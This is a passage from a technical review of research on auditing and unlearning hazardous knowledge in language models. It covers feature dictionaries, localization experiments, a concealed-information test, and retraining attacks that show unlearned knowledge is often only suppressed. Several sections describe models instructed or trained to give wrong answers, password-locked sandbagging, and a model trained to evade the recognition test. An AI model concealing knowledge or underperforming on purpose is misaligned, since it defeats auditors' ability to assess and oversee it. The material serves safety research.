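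One defence of dictionaries is that these comparisons tested them on the wrong task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that they are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Using dictionaries for discovery and probes for known concepts is reasonable, because nobody can train a probe for something they haven't thought of. But the unknown hazards auditors most want to find are probably rare in text, and dictionaries are worst at finding rare things.

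It is also hard to tell whether a dictionary has found the features that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of dictionaries on open-weight models: ordinary ones, and constrained ones whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The constrained dictionaries scored about as well as the ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on a standard test of interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single entries match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that a dictionary would reveal a hazardous feature if the model had one.

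### Finding the parameters that hold a fact

Most parameter searches focus on the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers outputs a weighted sum of rows of parameters, called value vectors, and the input determines the weight of each row. Some rows seem closely tied to one concept. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports hundreds of these "concept vectors" in two open-weight models. Deleting them removed the associated knowledge, while standard unlearning methods barely changed them. The paper's benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers found such vectors, so it shows that some knowledge is localized but not how much.

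Researchers can't easily check a search for the parameters that store a fact in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which parameters those are. Comparing one search method with another isn't enough, since they could agree and both be wrong. Two teams got around this by putting facts into parameters they chose.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested two ordinary models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They tried to make the models forget a tenth of these, changing only the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant according to one of three localization methods, or a random 10%. They then scored the trade-off between forgetting the chosen answers and retaining the others, where higher is better. The random choice scored higher than all three methods in both models,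 with 0.529 against their 0.491 to 0.525 in one and 0.582 against their 0.508 to 0.542 in the other.

The localization methods might have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues taught each model the answers to be forgotten while allowing only a randomly chosen 10% of its value vectors to change. They then ran four unlearning methods, either on those vectors or on a different 10%. Knowing the true location gave no reliable advantage, and no difference was statistically significant (all *p*-values were above 0.3). They also trained the layers directly to match the outputs of a model that had never learned the answers, and changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones. They conclude that there may be no single set of parameters that unlearning has to change.

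In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they tested whether the knowledge came back. They further trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided these people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew which 15% held the details of the people to be forgotten.

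They measured precision as the chance that an unlearning method changed a randomly chosen weight from this 15% more than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a simple method given the true locations scored 0.915. When forgetting was measured from the model's outputs, the best existing method did almost as well as the informed one, which fits what Lee and colleagues found. But after further training on other people's details, models treated with the informed method leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses. For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method did as well as the informed one after this training.

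Together, the experiments suggest that where a fact is stored matters little for stopping a model from stating it but may matter more for removing it from the weights. But both experiments are artificial. LACUNA scatters each group's details over individual weights at random, so an auditor looking for a meaningful cluster of parameters would not find one. Boglioni and colleagues say that ordinary models may not store memories in well-defined places.

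### More specialized parameters in stronger models

If denser storage always meant more mixing, parameters should become less specialized as models learn more. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in 20 open-weight models. They wrote questions about 525 Wikipedia subjects, such as historical figures and events. For each subject, they found the value vectors that were more active on its questions than on unrelated ones, switched off the top 10% to 50%, and asked the questions again. Their specialization score is

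|accuracy on other subjects − accuracy on this subject| / original accuracy

with both accuracies in the numerator measured after the vectors are off. A high score means that the model lost this subject and kept the rest.

The score correlated at 0.92 with models' original accuracy on the questions. It also rose with size, from 0.019 in a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters to 0.184 in one with 14 billion. Part of this could be arithmetic, because a model that answers more questions correctly has more accuracy to lose. But with four options per question, guessing limits the score to about 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.70 for the larger, a difference far too small to explain a tenfold rise. A more serious problem is that larger models may better withstand losing so many vectors, which would raise the score even if they stored subjects in the same way as smaller ones.

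The most useful comparison for the density argument is between ten training checkpoints of one model, OLMo 2 7B. Its size never changed, so as it learned more, it stored more knowledge per parameter. Specialization was near zero early on, stayed low as accuracy began to climb, and rose clearly only late in training, when accuracy was rising fastest. Within this range, greater density came with more separation between subjects. But the model may have been far from its storage capacity, and the pattern could reverse closer to that limit.

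Hong and colleagues also found less specialization for less popular subjects in the two models where they tested this. If hazardous details are rare in the training text, they are probably among the hardest to trace to particular parameters. Even for a specialized subject, this method identifies a large number of parameters. A tenth of the value vectors in a 7-billion-parameter model contains roughly 100 million parameters, while the technical manual in the earlier illustration would need the capacity of only 75,000.

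### Testing whether a model recognizes the answer

An auditor can check whether a fact is present in the weights without finding where it is stored. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the concealed information test, in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and check whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true detail.

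The test starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't withholding answers. For each question, Dingeto records the model's internal activity at the last token of every option and subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activity for the right one. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a "recognition direction". On a new question, the option whose activity points furthest along this direction counts as the one the model recognizes. Ten starting questions were enough to reach 82% accuracy on one model. A direction from one set of questions worked nearly as well on other sets, so an auditor could probably derive it from harmless questions.

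Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give wrong answers. The test still identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time on questions the models could answer, compared with 28% to 40% on questions they could not. Guessing would score 25%. Dingeto also tried the test on a model that other researchers had altered to answer properly only when given a password. On the WMDP questions that this model could answer with the password but got wrong without it, the test identified the correct option 93% of the time.

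The model also seems to use this direction. Adding it to the activity for a wrong option made one model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

The test gave a very different result after unlearning. RMU, a method introduced with WMDP, disrupts a model's activity on hazardous text. In one model, it lowered recognition from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known. Dingeto treats this as evidence of erasure, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. RMU interferes with the same activity that the test measures, so a low score may mean only that the signal is gone. The test also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

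A developer could deliberately defeat the test. Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition, and the reading fell to the level for unknown questions, even though the model could still answer 71% of the questions correctly when given a trigger. The results therefore apply only to models that nobody has trained to evade the test. The test can still work on models that were only prompted or trained to underperform.

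Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model can be read from its output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on the model's internal activity ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time. The scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" just before answering did almost as well, at 89%. "Yes" always scored higher, but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a wider margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

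In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost vanished (98.9% against 98.0%). The task tests logic rather than stored facts, so these figures may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. But they suggest comparing a probe with the output scores before concluding that a model is concealing something. If both perform well but the model's answers are poor, the model is miscalibrated; if only the probe performs well, someone who sees just the outputs can't detect the knowledge. When Villuri and colleagues gave the model long routes to follow on a grid, both measures were near chance, with no sign that it had computed the answer.

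Large models are better at concealing knowledge, which makes them harder to audit from text alone. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to detect concealment from outputs, but none beat chance on models above 70 billion parameters.

### Density, rarity, unknown targets and weak tools

Researchers can separate some of the reasons searches fail by experimenting on artificial activity, where they know every feature. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and gave each dictionary 3,200 entries, enough for every feature. An average of 20 features were active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one of four dictionary designs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, and one of these found only 3. All four designs faced the same crowding, so the failures came from the designs themselves.

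The team then varied how common the features were, from about 1 example in 16 to 1 in 300,000, while keeping the number of features, dimensions and average activity the same. The best design recovered 43% of the features, down from 99.9%, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Since the crowding had not changed, rarity alone caused the best design to miss more than half the features.

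Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *SynthSAEBench* how much labelled examples help. They put 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, which they estimate is as crowded as a model of about 2 billion parameters with a billion features. The best dictionary scored about 0.88 on a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Linear probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974, although only on the 4,096 most common features. Crowding still had some effect, as most dictionaries reconstructed the activity less accurately when the team squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions. Shi and colleagues caution that results like these hold only for the kind of artificial data used, and real features may not be simple directions.

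Density therefore looks like the smallest of the four obstacles when the goal is to show that knowledge is present. It could matter more for finding the parameters responsible, since an associative memory spreads every fact over the whole grid. But existing methods did little better than guessing in LACUNA, where the facts were confined to 15% of the eligible weights, so density isn't needed to explain their failure on ordinary models.

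Better tools help less when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. A probe requires labelled examples of the hazard, and the recognition test requires the correct answer to be among the options. Dingeto extends the test to open questions by using the model's own sampled answers as the options, but someone still has to think of the question. Specialists can write questions about known hazards, though they may have to keep the most sensitive questions secret. If no specialist has thought of a hazard, the auditor has only feature dictionaries, which find common concepts much more reliably than rare ones.

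## Does shared structure make unlearning more costly?

Step 3 of the density argument includes the claim that removing hazardous knowledge does more damage to knowledge the developer wanted to keep when the two share structure. Almost any model will lose some of that wanted knowledge if unlearning goes on long enough, so a fair comparison needs models from which the same amount of hazardous knowledge has been removed. If the claim is right, then of two models that have had biology removed equally well, the one that mixed biology more thoroughly with other subjects will have lost more of those subjects.

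Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that had never read any biology would probably be worse at medicine too. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore counts only damage that retraining without the unwanted data would have avoided. Retraining a large model is expensive, so many experiments measure the total loss instead.

### Six models with different degrees of separation

According to Wybitul and colleagues, earlier studies of entanglement kept the model fixed and changed the data or the unlearning method, so their results could have had other causes. Their own experiment kept the data and methods fixed and changed the model.

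Their six models were trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment formed an "adjacent" group, which was not given to the unlearning methods. The remaining articles were the retain set. The parameters reserved for biology were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each of the 16 layers.

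While the steering was on, biology articles could change only the reserved parameters. For a random tenth of the other articles, the team switched those parameters off so the model learned to work without them. The rest of the text trained the whole model as usual. The steering was on for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model. Other researchers developed this technique, selective gradient masking, to make knowledge of a subject removable, but Wybitul and colleagues used it only to vary entanglement and left the reserved parameters in place.

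To measure entanglement, they averaged the final layer's activity over each test passage, which gave one point per passage and a cloud of points per subject. They then compared the clouds using three standard statistics, one of which compares the spread within each cloud with the gap between them. On all three, longer steering separated biology from the retained subjects, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. The adjacent and retained subjects also drifted apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

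The team applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. On the usual natural-log scale, this means the typical probability of the correct next word had fallen by about a third.

| Unlearning method | What it does | Damage to retained subjects, most entangled model compared with most separated | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
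| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less probable while training on retained text | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | Pushes the parameters away from their old values while training on retained text | About 1.3 times as much | Same direction, small differences |
| RMU | Disrupts the model's activity on biology text | About 4 times as much | No clear pattern |

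The result for gradient ascent is the most convincing. For weight divergence, the margins of error overlapped. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained subjects as weight divergence did, so a fourfold difference would hardly matter in practice. One lightly steered model also did as well under RMU as the most separated ones. The adjacent subjects best match the dual-use problem, since a developer removing hazardous biology would want to keep medicine and chemistry. For those subjects, only gradient ascent gave a clear difference.

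Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because the altered training may have changed other properties of the models. One obvious possibility is the location of knowledge, since the steering also concentrated biology in a few parameters. Lee and colleagues found that knowing a fact's true location gave no reliable advantage, which makes location less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

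The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of density. The six models were the same size and were trained on the same text. If they stored about the same number of bits, the damage from gradient ascent varied fourfold at roughly constant density.

### Damage to closely related knowledge

Researchers can't set the degree of entanglement in ordinary models, but they can check which knowledge unlearning damages. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorted test material into three groups by distance from the forget set. For every combination of model and method, the damage was greatest in the nearest group and least in the farthest. With plain gradient ascent, one 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity (roughly, the effective number of equally likely next words) rose almost 13-fold on the nearest group. Two gentler methods raised it by a factor of 1.05 to 1.65. The choice of forget set mattered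 less, with a 2.15-fold spread across 100 sets in one model under gradient ascent.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern with distance measured in the model's internal representations. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that standard methods work well on isolated knowledge, such as the lives of fictitious authors, but cause severe forgetting of neighbouring harmless knowledge in dual-use fields. A method's good results on fictitious authors may therefore be a poor predictor of its results on hazardous biology.

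For image generators, there is even a proof that some damage is unavoidable. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, consider the region of a model's activity that produces a concept such as "horse". They write κ for the share of that region that other concepts also occupy, and ε for the highest chance that any prompt still produces a horse after unlearning. Under their assumptions,

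damage to other concepts ≥ κ(1 − ε) / *L*

where *L* is the most that the chance of a horse can change for each unit of movement in the activity. If a prompt used to produce a horse almost every time and now does so with probability ε at most, the activity must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/*L*. A share κ of the region belongs to other concepts as well, so their activity has to move too.

In tests on Stable Diffusion, the most thorough of the highlighted methods preserved less as κ rose. Its preservation score for neighbouring concepts was 31.96 after erasing "castle" (κ = 0.27) and 1.81 after erasing "dog" (κ = 0.89). Some of this trend comes from the choice of neighbours. Those for "dog" included "puppy" and "labrador", and a model that has forgotten dogs should fail on both. The theorem also counts any change in a neighbour's activity as damage, even if the pictures still look right.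 Developers removing hazardous biology similarly have to decide which neighbouring knowledge should go.

The amount of overlap needed to cause trouble is easier to calculate for two features. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that a linear edit can keep one feature exactly and cancel another unless their directions lie on the same line. If the directions overlap by ρ, the edit has to amplify activity in some direction by a factor of at least

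1 / √(1 − ρ²)

For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap ρ is typically about 1/64 and the factor is 1.0001, so the overlap has almost no effect on the edit. The factor rises to 2.3 at an overlap of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. In small networks where the two features pointed in opposite directions, removing one feature more than doubled the error on the other, from 0.020 to 0.046. The calculation covers only one pair, and an edit that must protect thousands of features is more constrained. Still, the calculation suggests that a few strong overlaps matter more than the slight overlap between most pairs.

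### Entities that share directions

Language models do contain some pairs of entities whose representations overlap strongly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looked for such pairs in two models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. They counted two entities, such as a company and a film, as sharing directions if their whitened representations overlapped by at least 0.9 in one or more layers. They then unlearned the partners of certain entities and tested the model on those entities, which were not targets for removal.

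A separate model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On average, scores fell by 0.331 for entities whose partners had been unlearned and by 0.082 for unrelated ones. When the team instead unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities, scores for the first group fell by only 0.052. The partners' names had little in common (a text overlap of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1), and their meanings were only moderately similar. A developer who checked only obviously related subjects for damage could therefore miss some of it.

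Gentler unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one series of tests, eight passes over the forget set lowered scores by 0.800 for the entities to be forgotten and by 0.855 for their partners. A single pass lowered them by only 0.033 and 0.066, so it did little damage to knowledge of the partners but also removed very little of the targeted knowledge.

The team acknowledges a weakness in its comparison with random entities, which matched the number of requests but not how thoroughly the model forgot the entities named in them. The amount of overlap also depends on how it is measured. In a sample of 30 pairs, the overlap was almost perfect when the input contained only the names, but 0.26 when it contained questions about the entities, compared with about 0.13 for unrelated pairs.

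These results support the link between overlap and damage, but not the idea that high knowledge density makes everything hard to remove. Removing the random entities did little harm, even though they were in the same models at the same density.

### Well-connected facts

Entanglement could also affect whether the unwanted facts themselves survive. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions about Harry Potter and about US senators. They built a network for each subject by linking people and things that appear together in the source text. The entanglement score of a question is the sum, over everything it names, of

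number of mentions × 0.85^(links to the nearest central figure)

A central character adds 1 to the score, and someone two links away adds about 0.72.

Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trains a model to replace the facts with generic text, weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other method, which directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text while holding other outputs steady, made them negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25.

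Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so direct suppression changes those parameters repeatedly. If so, entanglement among the unwanted facts can make them easier to remove, and only entanglement with retained knowledge is a problem.

They also reworded questions to change the score without changing what was asked. Raising the score increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after the replacement method but reduced them from 13% to 4% after direct suppression. The team treats this as evidence of cause and effect inside the model. However, the score comes from the question and the source text, not from the weights, and a question that names more people also contains more clues. Extra clues could explain the increase but not the decrease. The study also did not test how entanglement affects damage to retained knowledge,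 so it is only indirectly relevant to step 3.

### Training on more of the unwanted material

If entanglement makes a subject hard to control, a developer might want the model to represent that subject more distinctly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that training on more of the unwanted material may do this. They began with a toy transformer that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, and measured each feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank with more examples of them.

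They then trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the total. To make the trained models less toxic, the team steered them by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the models wrote.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity of output (0 to 100) | Loss on ordinary text |
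|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 3.23 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic without steering but much easier to correct. With weak steering, its output was less than half as toxic as the clean model's, at almost the same loss on ordinary text. The benefit was largest when about 10% of the training text was toxic. It also appeared after fine-tuning on preferred answers, which changes the weights. Toxicity was then 27.45 for the model trained with 10% toxic text and 38.86 for the model trained with none.

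The evidence that toxicity became less entangled is weaker in these models than in the toy one. It rests mainly on probes, which detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained on 25% toxic text than in the clean one. That could simply mean the model had learned more about toxicity. Steering also leaves the knowledge in place, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without steering.

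Filtering training data reduces how much a model learns about a hazard, but whatever gets through may be more entangled with ordinary knowledge, and so harder to remove later. Adding hazardous text could make the subject more distinct from ordinary knowledge, but it would also teach the model more about it. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that unlearning works less well on facts that were more common in the training data, at every model size tested.

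For hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model, this trade probably isn't worth making. A model has to recognize toxicity, a broad quality of language, to avoid it, but it can refuse to give detailed instructions for a weapon without knowing them. Separating a subject also doesn't require extra text, since Wybitul and colleagues did it by changing the training procedure but not the text.

### Model size and the missing experiment

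These studies support one part of step 3, that entangled knowledge is harder to remove. The controlled experiment is the best evidence, and the work on overlapping entities suggests that the effect also occurs in larger models. None of the studies shows that storing more bits per parameter causes the entanglement.

The closest thing to a test of density comes from image classifiers. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, trained networks of up to 21 widths on the same images and retuned five unlearning methods for each width. The methods usually made wider networks forget more with a reasonable loss of accuracy. They could change a wider network's decisions near the forgotten images while leaving most of its other decisions unchanged. The density argument predicts this result if wider networks store fewer bits per parameter.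 But the wider networks also memorized more of their training images, so stored bits rose along with parameters, and nobody measured the ratio.

Comparisons of language models point the same way. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the same fictitious biographies, then made them unlearn a tenth of the biographies. The models forgot roughly equally well, but the larger ones performed better on what they were meant to keep. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters degraded less than one with 7 billion as the forget set grew, and attributes this to the larger model's spare parameters. Neither result separates the effect of spare parameters from the other advantages of a larger model.

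Unlearning may also leave more hidden knowledge in larger models. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* reports that, after gradient ascent, models answered questions about the unwanted facts poorly but recalled the same facts better in biographies, and that this gap grew with model size. Some of the apparent advantage of larger models could therefore come from suppressing facts more effectively without removing them.

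A direct test would vary the bits stored per parameter while keeping the data and the unlearning method the same. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies would suit this test because researchers can count the bits in them. Biographies of 100,000 people contain about 5.8 million bits. Models with 3.2, 6.4, 12.8 and 25.6 million parameters that learned them all would store about 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.23 bits per parameter. Researchers would then make each model forget the same 1,000 people to the same degree and compare the damage to the models' knowledge of the other 99,000.

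Larger models are usually wider, which reduces overlap between directions at any density. The researchers could therefore train one series of models that grows in width and another that grows only in depth. Depth and width made little difference to capacity in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so both series could cover the same densities. If damage rose with density in both series, density would be the likely cause, but if damage changed only with width, the room for directions would be a better explanation. Measuring entanglement in every model would show whether density causes damage by increasing entanglement.

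The facts about the invented people are mostly independent of one another, so a second version should include unwanted facts that depend on facts the model has to keep, as hazardous biology depends on ordinary biology.

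## Telling removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge

Unlearning studies usually measure success by how badly a model answers questions about the unwanted subject. Bad answers can mean that the knowledge is gone, that something stops the model from using it, or that unlearning has damaged the model so much that it can hardly answer anything. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting. Several tests can still show that knowledge has survived.

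### How gradient ascent and RMU work

Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a text. Gradient ascent goes the other way on the forget set:

new weights = old weights + *η* × ∇*L*

Here *L* is the loss on the unwanted text, ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* is the step size. Developers usually train on retained text at the same time to limit the damage. A related method, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the unwanted text as examples of bad answers.

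Gradient ascent makes the right words improbable, but it can do this without removing the facts, because a late adjustment that lowers the right word's score is enough. It also has no natural stopping point. In the invented biographies, a model that never learned a person's birth date would spread its probability over 67,200 dates, for a loss of 16 bits. Gradient ascent could push the loss to 20 bits, giving the right date a sixteenth of the probability it would get by chance. A model that does this for person after person must still hold information about which dates are right.

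RMU targets the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. It minimizes

‖*h*(*f*) − *cu*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*r*) − *h*₀(*r*)‖²

In the first term, *h*(*f*) is the altered model's activity in one chosen layer on hazardous text, *u* is a random direction fixed in advance, and *c* sets how far to push the activity along it. The second term keeps the altered model's activity on ordinary text, *h*(*r*), close to the original model's, *h*₀(*r*), and *α* balances the two terms. Later layers then receive something close to noise on hazardous text and nearly normal input otherwise. RMU usually changes only a few layers, so any facts stored in the others remain.

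### Right answers behind low scores

A model can score 25% on a four-option test and still give the right answer more probability than the wrong ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines publicly available models that other researchers had made to unlearn cybersecurity, and concludes that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

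*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, gives the study's main figures. On the usual test, where the model picks a letter from A to D, some models scored close to 25%. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared how much probability each model gave to the full text of each option. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

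The knowledge seemed to be hidden in two ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acted like a trigger that disrupted the internal computation, as expected from RMU's formula. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way. In models treated with gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers and was then suppressed near the output. A group of neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with one method.

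For two further unlearning methods, the researchers removed from the models' activity the single direction along which unlearning had shifted it. The models then ranked the right answer first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. This is strong evidence of suppression, because removing the same direction for every question can't supply the right answers. In a few models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning also brought back some answers. This evidence is a little weaker because the reset copies something from the original model, but these neurons respond to every kind of text, so they are unlikely to store facts about hacking.

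*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for personal details. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other outputs, a model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense and scored 100% for forgetting. But a method that reads the relevant output probabilities recovered 97% of the postcodes.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

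The cleanest test of removal comes from Deeb and Roger (October 2024). It assumes an attacker who has some of the facts that the model was supposed to have lost. The attacker fine-tunes the model on those facts, and the evaluator then asks it about other facts from the same group. The facts must be independent, as different people's birth dates are, so that knowing the first set doesn't help in guessing the second.

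Retraining can teach the model the format of the questions and undo a habit of answering badly, but it can't teach the answers to the second set, because they are not in the retraining data and can't be worked out from it. If the model gets those questions right afterwards, it must have stored the answers before retraining.

Retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning on facts from their original training, according to 凤凰网. Guessing inflates this figure. If a model scored 70% on four-option questions before unlearning, recovering 88% of that would bring it to about 62%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is already 36% of the original accuracy. Measured from the guessing level, the recovery is 37 points out of 45, or 82%, which still makes it unlikely that unlearning had removed most of the knowledge.

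On one of Deeb and Roger's datasets, unlike the others, retraining recovered nothing after they corrected an error in the data. For this dataset, they had fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. This suggests that knowledge added by fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. It also makes the other results more convincing, because it shows that the test doesn't detect hidden knowledge in every model. To check that the test does detect facts that are still present, they put facts into one set of layers and applied gradient ascent only to other layers, and the test detected those facts.

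Even after real removal, a model might quickly relearn knowledge from a little related training if the parts of that knowledge are connected, as in the plot of a novel. This can't explain the recovery of independent facts, such as a particular birth date, because the model can't infer them from related material. If the model's outputs still reveal the date, for example because the right answer is always the least probable one, then the information is still in the weights.

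The test is much better at showing that knowledge is present than that it is absent. A developer could train a model to resist fine-tuning, or to reveal the knowledge only after a password, and retraining might then recover nothing even though the knowledge is still there.

### Newer methods under the same pressure

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) offer an explanation in *RepSelect* for why retraining so easily reverses unlearning. They recorded a model's activity on hazardous biology text and found the directions along which it varied most. These directions carried general content, associated with words such as "virus", "outbreaks" and even "the". In one 8-billion-parameter model, the top 50 also accounted for 36% of the variation on ordinary text. Among the directions the team analysed, existing unlearning methods made 33% to 41% of their changes in those 50. A simulated attacker retraining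 the model made 34% of its changes there, so it was changing the same part of the model that unlearning had altered.

Their method, RepSelect, therefore weakens changes along the strongest shared directions. It multiplies the part of the update along direction *i* by

λ_min / λ*ᵢ*

where λ*ᵢ* measures how strong that direction is in the update and λ_min is the smallest such value among the 512 strongest. If a direction is 20 times as strong as the weakest of these, only 5% of the change along it remains. The share of changes in the top 50 falls to about 6%.

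The team compared RepSelect with five common methods, including RMU and NPO, on three models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. They then retrained each model for ten passes over hazardous examples and recorded its best result on different ones. RepSelect's drop in the probability of the right answer, from the original model to the retrained one, was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best other method.

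This is a real improvement, but a large ratio doesn't show that most of the knowledge is gone. If the best older method lowers the probability by one percentage point after retraining, a method that lowers it by ten points is ten times as good and may still leave a lot of knowledge. The retraining and test items were different but not independent in Deeb and Roger's strict sense, so some of the recovery could come from the model relearning biology during retraining, which would make RepSelect look worse than it is.

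Sondej and colleagues also found that longer unlearning runs made models look better before retraining but worse after it. When they tried to remove a tendency to produce abusive text about animals, the older methods matched RepSelect at first, but retraining completely reversed their effects. A developer who picks the method with the lowest score before retraining could therefore pick one of the least durable.

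Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested models with difficult prompts instead of retraining. They recorded each model's highest score on hazardous biology across a set of attempts to draw the answers out. They also wrote 100 harmless biology questions close to the hazardous subjects. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Unlearning method | Direct questions (%) | Highest score under adversarial prompts (%) | Harmless, closely related questions (%) |
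|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | not tested | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 |

RMU and SimNPO look equally good on direct questions, but under pressure the SimNPO model recovered most of what it had lost and the RMU model recovered almost nothing. Diamant and colleagues call RMU's erasure robust, but the last column shows that the RMU model also lost nearly all of the harmless biology. It may have resisted recovery because it had become unable to answer questions on anything resembling the hazard, whatever the prompt.

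*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B scored near the guessing level after RMU, then regained 28 percentage points when retrained. On three of the four models tested, the methods that looked best before retraining allowed the most recovery. The RMU result makes suppression more likely, although Dingeto took RMU's low score on the recognition test as evidence of erasure.

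In one case in the same study, retraining partly repaired a model that unlearning had broken and did not specifically restore the targeted knowledge. An evaluator can check for this by testing unrelated subjects before and after retraining. If those scores rise as much as the scores on hazardous subjects, general repair could explain the recovery.

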